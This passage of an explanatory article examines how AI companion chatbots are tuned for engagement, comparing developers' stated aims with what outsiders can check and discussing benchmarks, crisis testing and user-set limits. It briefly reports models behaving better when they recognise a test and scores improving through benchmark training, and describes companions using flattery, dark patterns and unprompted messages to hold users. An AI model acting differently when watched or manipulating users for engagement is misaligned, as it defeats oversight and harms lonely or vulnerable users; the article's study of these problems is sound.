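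Research on phone notifications suggests how companies might limit unprompted messages. In a two-week trial with 237 people in India, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues found that delivering notifications in three daily batches left people less stressed and in better moods than usual delivery did. People who received none became more anxious. A companion app could likewise hold its messages until a time the user chooses, though a plea from a character might be harder to ignore than a news alert.

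### What companies say they optimise for

All five large American developers publish something about their aims, but outsiders can check much less about how they train and deploy their models.

| Company | Stated aim or practice | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Help people use their attention well instead of holding it | Replies and published scores, but not the weight given to each reward |
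| Anthropic | Make Claude engaging only in the way a trusted friend is | Its written principles and studies of use, but not how closely training follows them |
| Google | Test Gemini for harmful manipulation | The trial's methods and results, but not what the company measures in its live app |
| Meta | Make its AI characters engaging, within limits on safety and style | A detailed paper on training, but not the underlying data |
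| xAI | Seek the truth | Replies and brief model cards, but not how it tunes its companion characters |

Some of these aims fit poorly with what the companies do. OpenAI set a goal of increasing daily users within months of saying that it didn't measure success by time spent. xAI's stated aim concerns truth, but it sells Ani, a flirtatious companion whose relationship with the user advances through levels. Meta is the most open about pursuing engagement. In 2025 it confirmed that its characters could message people first. They could do so only within 14 days of a conversation in which the person had sent at least five messages, and they had to stop if the person didn't answer the first message.

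Outside testing has improved. In August 2026 Transluce, a research lab, published tests of how 77 versions of AI systems respond to simulated users in mental health crises. Newer models handled obvious crises much better than older ones but still sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave the lab special access so it could compare their consumer apps with the versions that developers use. Most testers can use only the developer versions, which can behave differently from the apps.

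### Cost, gaming and the user's own good

Short tests can exaggerate how much engagement a company would lose by making these changes. In the month-long trial, warm chatbots lost more than half of their early lead in engagement. Analysts at Meta reported in 2022 that sending Facebook users fewer notifications reduced visits at first, but that use recovered and then rose over about a year. But some losses may last, because a company that changes alone could lose people to a more flattering rival. A rule binding every company would remove that disadvantage.

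Companies can also improve a score without making users safer. Kran and colleagues suggest training models on DarkBench to remove dark patterns. That might help, but a high score afterwards could mean only that the model had learned how to answer that kind of prompt. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, which OpenAI acknowledges as a limitation of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. Singh and colleagues saw no sign that the models they tested recognised the test, but a model could do so without its reply showing it. Keeping the prompts secret makes a test harder to game. Randomised trials inside the live product would be better still, if companies let outsiders design them and publish the results.

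Every test also assumes a view of what is good for people. INTIMA counts "I'm here anytime" as encouraging companionship, yet a housebound person might want that. *CompanionBench* (2026) assumes that companionship can be valuable and tries to separate real support from a show of warmth. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom.

Companies could let users decide more of this by asking them, at a calm moment, how blunt the chatbot should be, when it may message them and how long they want to spend with it. The software would then keep to those settings when the user was lonely or tired. That suits most adults, but not young children or someone whose delusions have already shaped what they ask for. Someone else has to choose for them, and at present that is usually the company.
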